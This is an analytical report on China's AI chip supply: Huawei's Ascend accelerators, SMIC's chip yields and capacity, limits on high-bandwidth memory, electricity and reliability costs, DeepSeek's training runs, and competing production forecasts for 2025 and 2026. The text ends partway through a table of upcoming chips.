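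Electricity costs matter more in the big coastal cities. Fortune puts the price in Beijing and Shanghai at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would raise the Ascend's bill to $3,500 a year, $1,100 more than the half B300's. But 25 cents is probably not typical, since Tom's Hardware reports that inland prices are normally only about 30% below coastal ones.

### When power limits the size of a site

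Extra power use is a more serious problem when a data centre cannot get a bigger grid connection. Some of a site's electricity goes to cooling and other services. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Ye, 2025) reports that China brought its average PUE down to 1.48 under a plan that ended in 2023, and set a target of 1.25 for large data centres by 2025.

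A site with a 100 MW connection and a PUE of 1.25 has 80 MW for its computers, enough for 50,000 Ascend 950DTs or about 36,000 B300s. The B300s would have more than three and a half times as much 16-bit speed in total. Cheaper electricity would not narrow that gap, because the site is already using all the power its connection can supply.

A cold climate helps a little by lowering the PUE. A drop from 1.48 to 1.25 cuts a site's electricity use by 16%, which offsets part of the Ascend's disadvantage and is one attraction of Inner Mongolia. Water can also be a limit, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and many data centres evaporate water to remove it. Ye notes that Ningxia and Gansu, which are dry, require data centres to use water more efficiently.

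Grid connections are a bigger constraint in the United States than in China. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that a transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies. China generated 10.6 trillion kWh in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, and plans to add 1,500 GW of capacity by 2030. If each of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026 used as much power as a 950DT, they would need about 3 GW including cooling, which over a year is 0.25% of the electricity China generated in 2025.

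Individual projects are also small compared with the planned power capacity. The AI company DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The chips would need about 320 MW, including cooling, which is a sixth of the capacity planned for Envision's campus alone. But a discount of 5.6 cents per kWh on that much electricity would cost about $157 million a year, which may explain why provinces have said so little about how long such discounts will last.

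### Cheap power and idle data centres

Trivium China argues that abundant electricity frees Huawei from power limits that Nvidia has to design around, and that China's AI buildout will accelerate sharply once the country has enough chips. Fortune reports that Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 GW of spare power capacity by 2030, three times the bank's forecast of what the world's data centres will need.

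ASPI Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* objects that China has already tried building data centres where power is cheap, with poor results. The national Eastern Data, Western Computing programme encouraged construction in the west, and provinces competed to join. Some western sites now use only 20% to 30% of their capacity, against a government goal of more than 60%. They are short of fibre-optic connections, skilled staff and local customers, while data centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen strain the local grids. The article also treats the electricity discounts as a sign of weak demand.

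Shan and Patel examined an Ascend 950PR with no program running, and its management software showed a draw of 203 W, about a third of the Atlas 350's maximum. If such a chip draws 600 W when busy and is busy a quarter of the time, it uses twice as much electricity per token as one that is always busy. At 60% utilisation, it uses 22% more. A badly placed data centre could therefore waste more electricity on idle chips than it loses by choosing Ascend over the H20, unless the operator switches unused machines off.

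But the low utilisation figures cover data centres in general, many of which have ordinary servers or empty racks. AI chips are scarce. MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips* says the projected output of Chinese AI chips is a fraction of domestic demand. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the founder of the AI company MiniMax named limited computing power as the biggest constraint on the company's new M4 model. The discounts are weak evidence of low demand for AI computing, since they followed complaints about the cost of using domestic chips.

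Distance is also less of a problem for language models than for some other services. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a distance of 2,000 km adds roughly 20 milliseconds to a round trip. This delays the start of an answer but does not slow the tokens that follow. Training does not require quick responses to users.

Some western hubs are growing quickly. In Guian, a development zone in Guizhou, data operations used 1.93 billion kWh in the first half of 2026, 52% more than a year earlier, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI and Data Centers Surge in Guian* (2026). Existing sites may be busier or new ones may have opened, but either is hard to reconcile with a general collapse in demand. Cheap power seems to offset most of the cost of inefficient chips in some places, but it cannot make up for a shortage of chips.

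### Failures after the sale

A chip can pass every factory test and still fail in use. For example, a defect may thin a wire without breaking it, and the wire then fails after weeks or years of carrying current. These latent defects often have the same causes as the defects that ruin dies in the factory, so a process with more of one probably has more of the other. If, as an illustration, there were one latent defect for every hundred fatal ones, about 2% of Ascend 950 packages would have a latent defect at 0.26 defects per cm², compared with 0.7% at the 0.09 that TSMC reached at 7 nm. In a cluster of 8,192 chips, that would be about 170 faulty chips instead of 60. Manufacturers can remove many such chips by running them hot before shipping.

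Early failures also occur in clusters with no known connection to SMIC. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) whose operators reduced the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by dealing with recurring faults. *SIGMA* (2025) reports frequent disruptions when training on newly introduced accelerators but does not name their maker.

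A failure matters more in training than in serving users because training needs thousands of chips to work in step. One failed chip can stop them all, and the job then has to restart from its last saved state. Meta has published the most useful figures. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe a later job in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. The Llama 3 rate below assumes eight chips per server.

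| Cluster | Chips | Interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | up to 16,384 Nvidia H100s | about 3.8 | over 90% |
| Meta, later job | about 32,000 Nvidia GPUs | 2.3 | 95–97% |
| Any Ascend cluster | – | no published figure known | no published figure known |

No comparable failure rate for an Ascend cluster seems to have been published, so nobody outside Huawei and its customers can say whether Ascends fail more often than Nvidia's chips. A raw count would not settle the question, because companies count failures differently. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance's monitoring system detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months, while a job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97% of its time training. If all those failures had occurred on that job's servers, the rate would have been about 150 times Meta's, so the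 count presumably includes minor faults or failures in many other jobs.

Judging by Meta's list of causes, SMIC's dies would probably have to be very unreliable to dominate the failures in a cluster. In the later job, hardware accounted for 78% of interruptions, but faults in the GPU's computing circuits and on-chip memory caused less than 9%. If those faults became three times as common and all else stayed the same, total interruptions would rise by about 17%. High-bandwidth memory caused 23% of interruptions, so the less experienced Chinese suppliers of that memory could matter more to reliability than SMIC.

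Silent errors, in which a chip returns a wrong answer without reporting a fault, are rarer and harder to find. Salpekar and colleagues attributed 37 interruptions to these and other numerical faults, and traced them all to seven machines. In one case, 32 neighbouring values out of a model's two trillion suddenly became enormous. Some investigations took days. Meta looks for suspect machines by running identical training on each one several times and checking whether the results match.

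A die that is barely fast enough at its supply voltage can produce such errors as it ages or heats up, so lowering the voltage to save power increases the risk.

Because Ascend chips are slower, a training cluster also needs more of them and is interrupted more often, even if each chip is as reliable as Nvidia's. Matching the 16-bit speed of 20,000 B300s takes about 100,000 950DTs, which would have five times as many chip failures. Salpekar and colleagues found that a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 18 minutes and take up to ten minutes to recover, leaving only 44% of the time for training. They raised this to 80% by letting the rest of the cluster continue while the affected group of machines restarted. A Chinese company training on that many Ascends would need similar software.

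### DeepSeek's failed attempt

The best-known failure on Ascend was DeepSeek's attempt to train a model called R2. Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips after the success of its R1 model in early 2025. In August the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had run into "persistent technical issues", as quoted in insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team never completed a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference (running the finished model).

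The problems that Tom's Hardware calls "persistent Huawei hardware failures" involve both hardware and software. It lists unstable performance, slow connections between chips and the limits of CANN, Huawei's software for programming Ascend. The slow connections come mainly from the hardware's design, though software affects how well a job uses them. Unstable performance could come from bugs, overheating, bad cables or faulty chips. Ritwik Gupta, a researcher at Berkeley, also says Huawei's software is thought to be inferior to Nvidia's (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

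None of these accounts cites defective dies as a cause. Even if some chips did fail, SMIC may not have made them, since laboratories had found TSMC dies in Ascend chips from that period. We can therefore learn very little about SMIC's manufacturing from the R2 episode, though it is good evidence that Ascend was hard to train on in 2025.

### Later training runs

By mid-2026 several Chinese companies had trained large models on domestic chips. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) lists five models and reports that more laboratories were trying domestic chips for earlier phases of training. In June a team that included Huawei completed post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, for DeepSeek's V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) attributes the details to the Shenzhen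 government. The team updated all 1.6 trillion of the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

Later that month the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, another model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Shen (2026) calls it China's biggest AI model trained on local chips, and Udinmwen (2026) identifies the chips as Huawei's.

The fullest technical account of Ascend chips in use is *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), from China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab, though it has no chapter on hardware failures. The lab ran pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. The report shows how much software can change the performance of the same chips. On 1,024 of them, each training step initially took 36.4 seconds. The engineers cut this to 31.8 seconds by dividing the model among the chips differently, to 28.9 by stopping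 several chips from repeating the same calculation, and to 24.5 by rescheduling part of the work to free memory sooner.

Together these changes cut the time per step by a third. If the cluster's power stayed the same, they also cut the electricity per training token by a third, enough to offset 50% higher power use. But Nvidia's users optimise their software too, so the gap between Ascend and Nvidia chips would not necessarily close.

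Background programs also sometimes delayed the ordinary processors that prepare data and send instructions to the Ascends, leaving the AI chips idle. Reserving processor cores for training raised throughput by 1% to 2% on 512 chips and by 5% to 10% on 8,192. Delays that hardly matter in a small test can therefore slow a large run noticeably, which may be part of the reason DeepSeek struggled. According to the report, the 910C is strong at matrix arithmetic but weaker at other calculations and in memory bandwidth, so the laboratory chose a model with fewer, wider layers. This raised training throughput by about 10%.

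DeepSeek now relies on Ascend chips in its commercial service. In December 2026 it released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek says its own operations have shown that Ascend can serve users to the highest standards (Chu, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, 2026). DeepSeek is a close partner of Huawei, so this is not an independent assessment, but a company would be unlikely to keep serving customers on chips that failed constantly.

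DeepSeek also reportedly plans to return to Ascend chips for training. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the plan to industry sources quoted in the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily. Li reports in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) that the 950 would be the main training chip. Failure records from that run would be much better evidence about SMIC than the experience with the 910C, because the 950's logic dies come from SMIC.

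## From wafers to AI computing

Analysts use production models to estimate China's output of AI chips. These models calculate how many finished chips a company can assemble from its wafers and memory. SMIC's yield affects only the supply of logic dies, so a higher yield adds no computing power if memory runs out first.

### Two limits on output

In these models, a year's output is the smaller of two numbers, less packaging losses. "Chip" here means a finished package.

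- Chips that logic allows = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ logic dies per chip
- Chips that memory allows = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip

At 20,000 wafers a month, the most that Patel and colleagues assume in their baseline forecast, SMIC would make 240,000 wafers a year for the Ascend. These would hold 19.2 million dies of 665 mm². Each Ascend 910C needs two working dies and eight stacks of HBM.

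Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that CXMT, China's main memory maker, would produce about two million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. The table uses the lower figure, which allows eight stacks for each 910C, and also applies Epoch AI's assumption that 80% of packages survive assembly.

| | 20% yield | 40% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Working logic dies | 3.8 million | 7.7 million |
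| Chips that logic allows | 1.9 million | 3.8 million |
| Chips that domestic HBM allows | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Finished chips after packaging losses | 200,000 | 200,000 |

Doubling the yield adds no chips in this case. The yield would have to fall below about 3% before logic became the limit.

A better yield would still free up wafers. Making the dies for 250,000 packages takes about 2,600 wafers a month at a 20% yield and 1,300 at 40%. SMIC could use the 1,300 wafers saved each month to make about five million phone processors a year, or to make another designer's AI chips if that designer had the memory for them.

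With fewer wafers, yield would matter more. If the Ascend received only 2,000 wafers a month, a 20% yield would supply enough logic dies for 192,000 packages, and these dies would limit output. A 26% yield would supply enough for 250,000, the most that the memory supply allows. Any further improvement would reduce the number of wafers needed without increasing output.

A failed package, unlike a defective die, wastes memory as well as logic. If 90% of packages worked instead of 80%, the same two million memory stacks would produce 225,000 working chips instead of 200,000. While memory is short, Huawei therefore gains more computing from better packaging than from better yields at SMIC.

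### Three estimates for 2025

In 2025 the US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Patel and colleagues thought this was far too low and forecast 805,000. They estimated SMIC's capacity, the Ascend's share of it and the yield, added Huawei's stock of TSMC dies, then capped the total at the number of chips the available high-bandwidth memory could support. Without that cap, their forecast would have been 1,175,000.

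J.P. Morgan forecast far fewer logic dies. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, the bank expected Chinese factories to supply Huawei with the equivalent of 600,000 to 650,000 dies of 700 mm² in 2025. Patel and colleagues' forecast of SMIC's output that year amounts to nearly 2.5 million dies.

The dies J.P. Morgan estimated would make 240,000 to 260,000 910Cs after packaging losses, close to the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000. The department may have been estimating what Chinese factories could supply, leaving out the TSMC dies. Its figure was clearly too low as an estimate of total shipments, because the market researcher IDC counted more than 300,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in the first half of 2025 alone, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

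Patel and colleagues must be wrong that at most 20,000 wafers a month would produce "millions of Ascend die per month", because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies. At a 20% yield, 320,000 of those dies would work, and at a 40% yield, 640,000 would. Patel and colleagues probably meant millions per year. Their forecast for the last quarter of 2025, as reported by Tom's Hardware, was 1.2 million dies, or 400,000 a month.

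Tom's Hardware also reports that SemiAnalysis, the firm behind the model, forecast more than five million dies in the last quarter of 2026, using half of SMIC's advanced capacity at a yield below 50%. That is more than the firm's own capacity estimate allows. It expected advanced capacity to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and half of that would supply at most 3.6 million dies a quarter at a 50% yield. The firm's claim that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else is consistent with the estimate, since 60,000 wafers a month would supply 23 million at a 40% yield.

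### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI starts by estimating how much memory Huawei can get from each source. It then matches each kind of memory to a chip that can use it and adds up the chips. The table converts these chips into H100-equivalents using Epoch AI's method, which divides a chip's speed in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, by that of Nvidia's H100. An Ascend 950 counts as about 0.51 of an H100. The 910C does not natively support FP8, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead, and the chip counts as about 0.79 of an H100.

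| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably a relative of LPDDR phone memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The older 910C makes up 29% of the chips but supplies 39% of the computing. Its memory comes mostly from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Chips with Chinese HBM supply only 14% of the computing.

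Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. That is 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, each with 6.6 times the computing power on average, for a total about 26 times Huawei's. A better yield at SMIC can increase the number of chips Huawei gets but does little to improve the performance of each one.

The estimate has a weakness on the logic side. Half of the chips are 950PRs, and their number comes from a report of Huawei's plans, not from a calculation of what SMIC can make. Epoch AI assumes that HBM limits domestic production, and acknowledges that its figures for that production would be upper bounds if logic or packaging ran short first.

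### What Huawei has shipped so far

IDC's count of shipments in the first half of 2026 is the latest broad check on these forecasts. TechNode reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China and Nvidia shipped 678,000, which was 44% fewer than it shipped a year earlier. Huawei had 28% of the market and Nvidia 34%, so the whole market was about two million chips. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%.

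The Huawei figure fits Epoch AI's model well. Epoch AI estimates 1.18 million 950PRs and 910Cs for the year, or 590,000 per half-year. This comparison leaves out the 950DT because Huawei did not plan to release it until the fourth quarter. If Huawei repeats its first-half shipments in the second half and also ships all 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates, its total for the year will be about 1.46 million. If the 950DT is late, the total will be closer to 1.15 million. DeepSeek's planned cluster of 160,000 950DTs would use half of that chip's estimated output for 2026.

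Patel and colleagues had forecast that Huawei could not make a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They rejected slower memory such as LPDDR as an alternative because they thought it unsuitable for leading language models. But Huawei seems to have built its highest-volume chip around such memory, which is probably the main reason it is on course to make more than a million.

J.P. Morgan's forecast may also be too low. The bank expected Chinese factories to supply Huawei with the equivalent of 800,000 to 850,000 dies of 700 mm² in 2026. By area, that is enough for about 560,000 to 600,000 Ascend 950s after packaging losses. Unused dies from earlier years could add roughly 280,000 to 420,000 910Cs, based on the bank's figures for 2025 and the estimates of Huawei's TSMC stock. The total would be about a million chips at most. If Huawei ships more than that in 2026, SMIC is probably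 making more good dies than the bank expected, unless many of the chips have only one die.

In a broader forecast, TrendForce expects shipments of high-end AI chips in China to reach five million in 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). If TrendForce counted chips as IDC does, three million would have to ship in the second half, so the two firms probably use different definitions, which makes their figures harder to compare.

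### The HBM stockpile and Chinese production

Chinese companies acquired about 13 million stacks of HBM, mostly from Samsung, before the controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI assumes Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million stacks of 16 GB each. By its estimate, Huawei then made 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. With one package in five failing, those chips used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after packaging losses. HBM smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 910Cs, which gives the 430,000 in the model.

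The result is sensitive to packaging yield, which affects both how many stacks Huawei has left and how many it will lose in future. If 90% of packages survived in both periods, the stockpile would support another 410,000 910Cs instead of another 280,000.

For Chinese HBM, Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT would increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month in 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut the number of Ascends that Chinese HBM can support in 2026 by three quarters. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all the HBM from XMC, a smaller producer.

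The result agrees closely with the older forecast by Patel and colleagues. The 240,000 950DTs, with 96 GB each, would use 29 million GB of HBM, including packaging losses. The forecast's two million stacks would hold 32 million GB at the 910C's stack size of 16 GB. But the two estimates are not independent, because both rely on SemiAnalysis's view of CXMT.

Even this modest supply estimate may be too high. Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year* in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source. If Chinese HBM contributed nothing in 2026, Epoch AI's total would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents.

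CXMT has plenty of wafers for ordinary memory. HBM is harder because the manufacturer has to make vertical connections through each memory die and then stack the dies without breaking them. Patel and colleagues say that CXMT had not installed enough of the equipment for this. With enough of it, they say, China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks from less than half of its memory wafers. Ordinary memory is also very profitable now, so CXMT may have less commercial reason to convert its lines quickly. Zhang reports that CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was seven times that of a year earlier, partly because a shortage raised prices.

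### Smuggled memory and higher prices

*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes a route that the news site The Information uncovered. American rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but whether a package containing HBM can be exported depends on its processor. One smuggler runs a company that designs processors too weak for data centres. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to these processors, and the packages go legally to Hong Kong. Couriers then carry them into mainland China, where workshops heat them to soften the solder and remove the memory.

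Many smuggled HBM stacks crack or warp in transit, so Huawei can use less than the amount smuggled. The Information found no reliable figure for that amount. Samsung and SK Hynix told the publication that they comply with the export rules.

Epoch AI uses the financial accounts of two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, to estimate memory smuggling. It treats unusually high revenue as smuggling, converts that revenue into memory at $15 per GB and assumes that Huawei gets 80% of the memory. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative.

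The model's estimate of 80,000 chips could be too high or too low. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that an HBM3E unit now costs about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is one stack of 24 to 36 GB, the old price is consistent with $15 per GB, but the new one is $110 to $170 per GB. If the distributors now charged that much, the same revenue would represent only about a tenth as much memory. However, they may charge far less than a broker, and their accounts don't cover other smugglers.

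The shortage has also raised the price of finished chips. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, for a 950DT card in September. That was 20% to 50% more than two months earlier and almost twice the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed. Four memory stacks at the broker's price would account for $16,000 of the quoted price. The price of a 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000.

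At these prices, memory probably costs Huawei much more than logic. The earlier estimate for a pair of 910C dies from SMIC was about $1,550, even assuming SMIC's yield was a third of TSMC's. Halving that cost through better yields would save less than the price of one smuggled memory stack.

### Is memory or logic scarcer?

Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues both conclude that memory limits Huawei more than logic does. The best recent evidence is Stan's report that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM. Huawei would have little reason to do so if it were also short of logic dies for those chips. Patel and colleagues add that during trade talks in 2025, Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

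Other analysts emphasise SMIC's capacity. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) says that Huawei, Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, T-Head and Kunlunxin all depend on N+2 for their best products. It adds that SMIC has little room to expand because it cannot freely import critical equipment and spare parts, and that the switch to Chinese tools is making its lines less stable. N+3 offers limited relief because its yield is low, at around 20% by TrendForce's estimate.

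Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe a longer queue for SMIC's capacity, with 15 chipmakers competing for it. They call this capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. This does not imply that capacity is a tighter limit than memory, so their view is compatible with Epoch AI's.

Reports of strong demand also do not show which part is in short supply. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that Huawei had sold out of the 910C by August 2026, but a shortage of either part could explain that. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC was raising prices with its factories almost full, but most of its capacity is for older kinds of chip.

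A rough count of the wafers China needs helps explain the disagreement. The table below covers the Ascends in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, twice the first-half shipments of T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon, and an assumed 20 million Huawei phone processors. It treats each rival AI chip as a single 665 mm² die from SMIC and allows for 20% packaging losses on all the AI chips.

| Product | Number | Yields assumed | Wafers a month, lower yield | Wafers a month, higher yield |
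|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 1.07 million | 20% or 35% | 7,800 | 4,500 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 20% or 40% | 5,600 | 2,800 |
| Four rivals' AI chips | 760,000 | 20% or 40% | 4,900 | 2,500 |
| Phone processors | 20 million | 60% or 75% | 6,200 | 4,900 |
| Total | | | 24,500 | 14,700 |

The total is uncertain. Huawei could take some of its 910C dies from stock, and some rivals may use older or foreign-made dies. But the table leaves out several smaller designers and Huawei's server processors.

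The gap between published capacity estimates is wider than this range. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and called that conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that all of China was producing fewer than 20,000 such wafers, presumably per month, in February 2026.

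Capacity around the end of 2025 is the right comparison for most of 2026, because SMIC's chips take so long to make. J.P. Morgan estimates six months from starting a wafer to finishing its dies, and two more for packaging and assembly. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC needs 90 to 100 days for a 7 nm wafer and one to two months for advanced packaging. If SMIC increased its capacity or yield today, customers would therefore not receive more chips until mid-2027.

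If SMIC had 45,000 wafers a month, it had far more than it needed in either column, and memory was clearly the limit. If China had fewer than 20,000, they would run short at the lower yields and might be just enough at the higher ones. The dispute about the bottleneck is therefore largely about SMIC's capacity and partly about its yield.

The lower capacity estimate fits the reports of a queue better. With a capacity of 45,000 advanced wafers a month, SMIC would be leaving capacity for 20,000 to 30,000 unused while its customers competed for more. Some of that capacity could have been new equipment that was not yet running well, which would also explain the gap between the two estimates. Either way, China probably has less spare logic capacity than Patel and colleagues expected.

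Different companies may also face different limits. Huawei accounts for most of China's domestic output, and Epoch AI assumes it gets most of the HBM. A smaller designer may be short of both wafers and memory. Cambricon reportedly aimed to ship 500,000 accelerators in 2026, but IDC's figures imply only about 100,000 in the first half. TrendForce had predicted that a lack of N+2 capacity would hold it back. Reuters reports that Cambricon also raised its prices because of the cost of HBM, so either N+2 capacity or HBM could explain the shortfall.

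### How the Ascend 950PR makes yield matter again

Huawei can make the 950PR without HBM, so once it has used all its HBM, it can put any remaining logic dies into 950PRs. The supply of good dies from SMIC then affects the total again. Epoch AI thinks CXMT was already making enough LPDDR in early 2026 for hundreds of thousands of these chips.

If SMIC set aside 5,000 wafers a month for the 950PR, those wafers would hold 8.6 million dies of 400 mm² a year. With enough memory and packaging for every die, Huawei would get about 690,000 finished chips after packaging losses at a 20% yield, and 1.37 million at 40%. The extra chips would be equivalent to about 350,000 H100s, which would raise Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output by 40% but equal only 1.5% of Nvidia's.

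The 950PR is made on N+3, so spare N+2 capacity does not help produce it unless SMIC can convert the equipment. Huawei's newest phone processors also use N+3. Nobody has published a reliable split of SMIC's capacity between the two processes, and there could be a shortage of N+3 logic dies even if SMIC's total capacity looks sufficient.

Customers can also make good use of only a limited number of 950PRs. Huawei designed the chip to process prompts, and it reads its memory at only 1.6 TB per second, so it may generate text at only about 40% of the 950DT's speed. In Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, the 950PR makes up half of Huawei's chips and 43% of their total arithmetic speed, but only about 31% of their memory bandwidth. A customer with plenty of 950PRs would still need chips with HBM to generate answers efficiently.

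The 950PR's price has also risen, from roughly 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000, according to Reuters. That suggests it is in short supply too, but the cause could be a shortage of logic dies, the general memory shortage or demand from buyers who could not get a 950DT. If Epoch AI is wrong and the 950PR does use a form of HBM, the chip does much less to shift the limit on production from memory to logic dies.

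Huawei can also make more chips from its HBM supply by putting less memory in each one. It offers the 950DT with either 96 GB or 144 GB, at the same bandwidth. The same amount of HBM is enough for 50% more chips at 96 GB than at 144 GB, but Huawei then needs 50% more logic dies.

### New factories and licensed processes

China plans to expand its advanced chipmaking capacity quickly. TrendForce reports that Nikkei's sources put the goal at 100,000 wafers within one to two years, and that some describe a further 500,000 by 2030. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC alone to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TechInsights has also considered a scenario in which SMIC doubles its capacity.

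The number of lithography machines does not rule out the nearer goal. By ASML's count, a 7 nm process without EUV needs 34 lithography steps, so 100,000 wafers a month would need 3.4 million exposures a month. If a scanner averages 3,000 exposures a day, 38 machines would be enough. China reportedly has 270 ASML scanners that can make 7 nm chips, though many make memory or older chips. Even if N+3 needs twice as many exposures, shortages of spare parts, inspection tools and other equipment look more likely to delay the plan than a shortage of scanners.

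Doubling the number of wafers adds as many good dies as doubling the yield. But new production lines may have lower yields at first, so output tends to grow more slowly than capacity.

Huawei is building its own factories. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei and its partners spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making them the world's fourth-largest buyer. The paper also cites reports that the factories' combined output could exceed SMIC's in 2026. According to Nikkei, the group includes PengXinWei, which develops chips and runs pilot lines for Huawei, and Dongguan Guangmao, which aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nm.

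These factories show little sign of having caught up with SMIC. Tom's Hardware doubted that Huawei's own factory could make chips good enough for data centres in 2025, and in August 2026 James still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry. Huawei's factories could eventually add wafers and free capacity at SMIC for companies such as Cambricon. Patel and colleagues also expect Huawei and SMIC to work together to raise yields.

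Hua Hong may add capacity sooner because it is reportedly licensing N+2 and N+3 from SMIC and does not have to develop a process from scratch. In September 2026, it completed its purchase of 97.5% of Huali, the affiliate developing 7 nm production (Chen, 2026, *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*). The deal puts the work under one company but does not add any wafers.

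Huali planned to start with a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. If it made Ascend 950 dies on 3,000 wafers a month at a 20% yield, a full year's production would be enough for about 410,000 finished chips. A licence gives Hua Hong access to SMIC's recipes, but Hua Hong's engineers still have to make them work on different machines. The American letters of April 2026 also halted some equipment shipments to two of Hua Hong's facilities. With an eight-month production cycle, wafers that Huali starts in December 2026 would not become AI chips until about August 2027.

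## Road maps, forecasts and the dispute over export controls

Huawei plans to release a faster generation of Ascend chips every year until 2030, although SMIC's process will probably improve only modestly in that time. Most of the extra speed will have to come from putting more silicon in each package, and later from stacking logic dies on top of each other, both of which make yield more important.

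### The next Ascend chips

In September 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, announced two chips for 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT, for training and text generation, is due in the first quarter and the 960PR in the third. Huawei had planned the 960 series for the fourth quarter, according to 董's *华为全联接大会* (2026). The 960DT will have 288 GB of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Wang also promised the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, with computing speed doubling each time, and Epoch AI lists a 990 for 2030. The speeds below assume that Huawei doubles speed as promised.

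| Chip | Release | SMIC process | 4-bit petaflops | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Early 2026 | N+3 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
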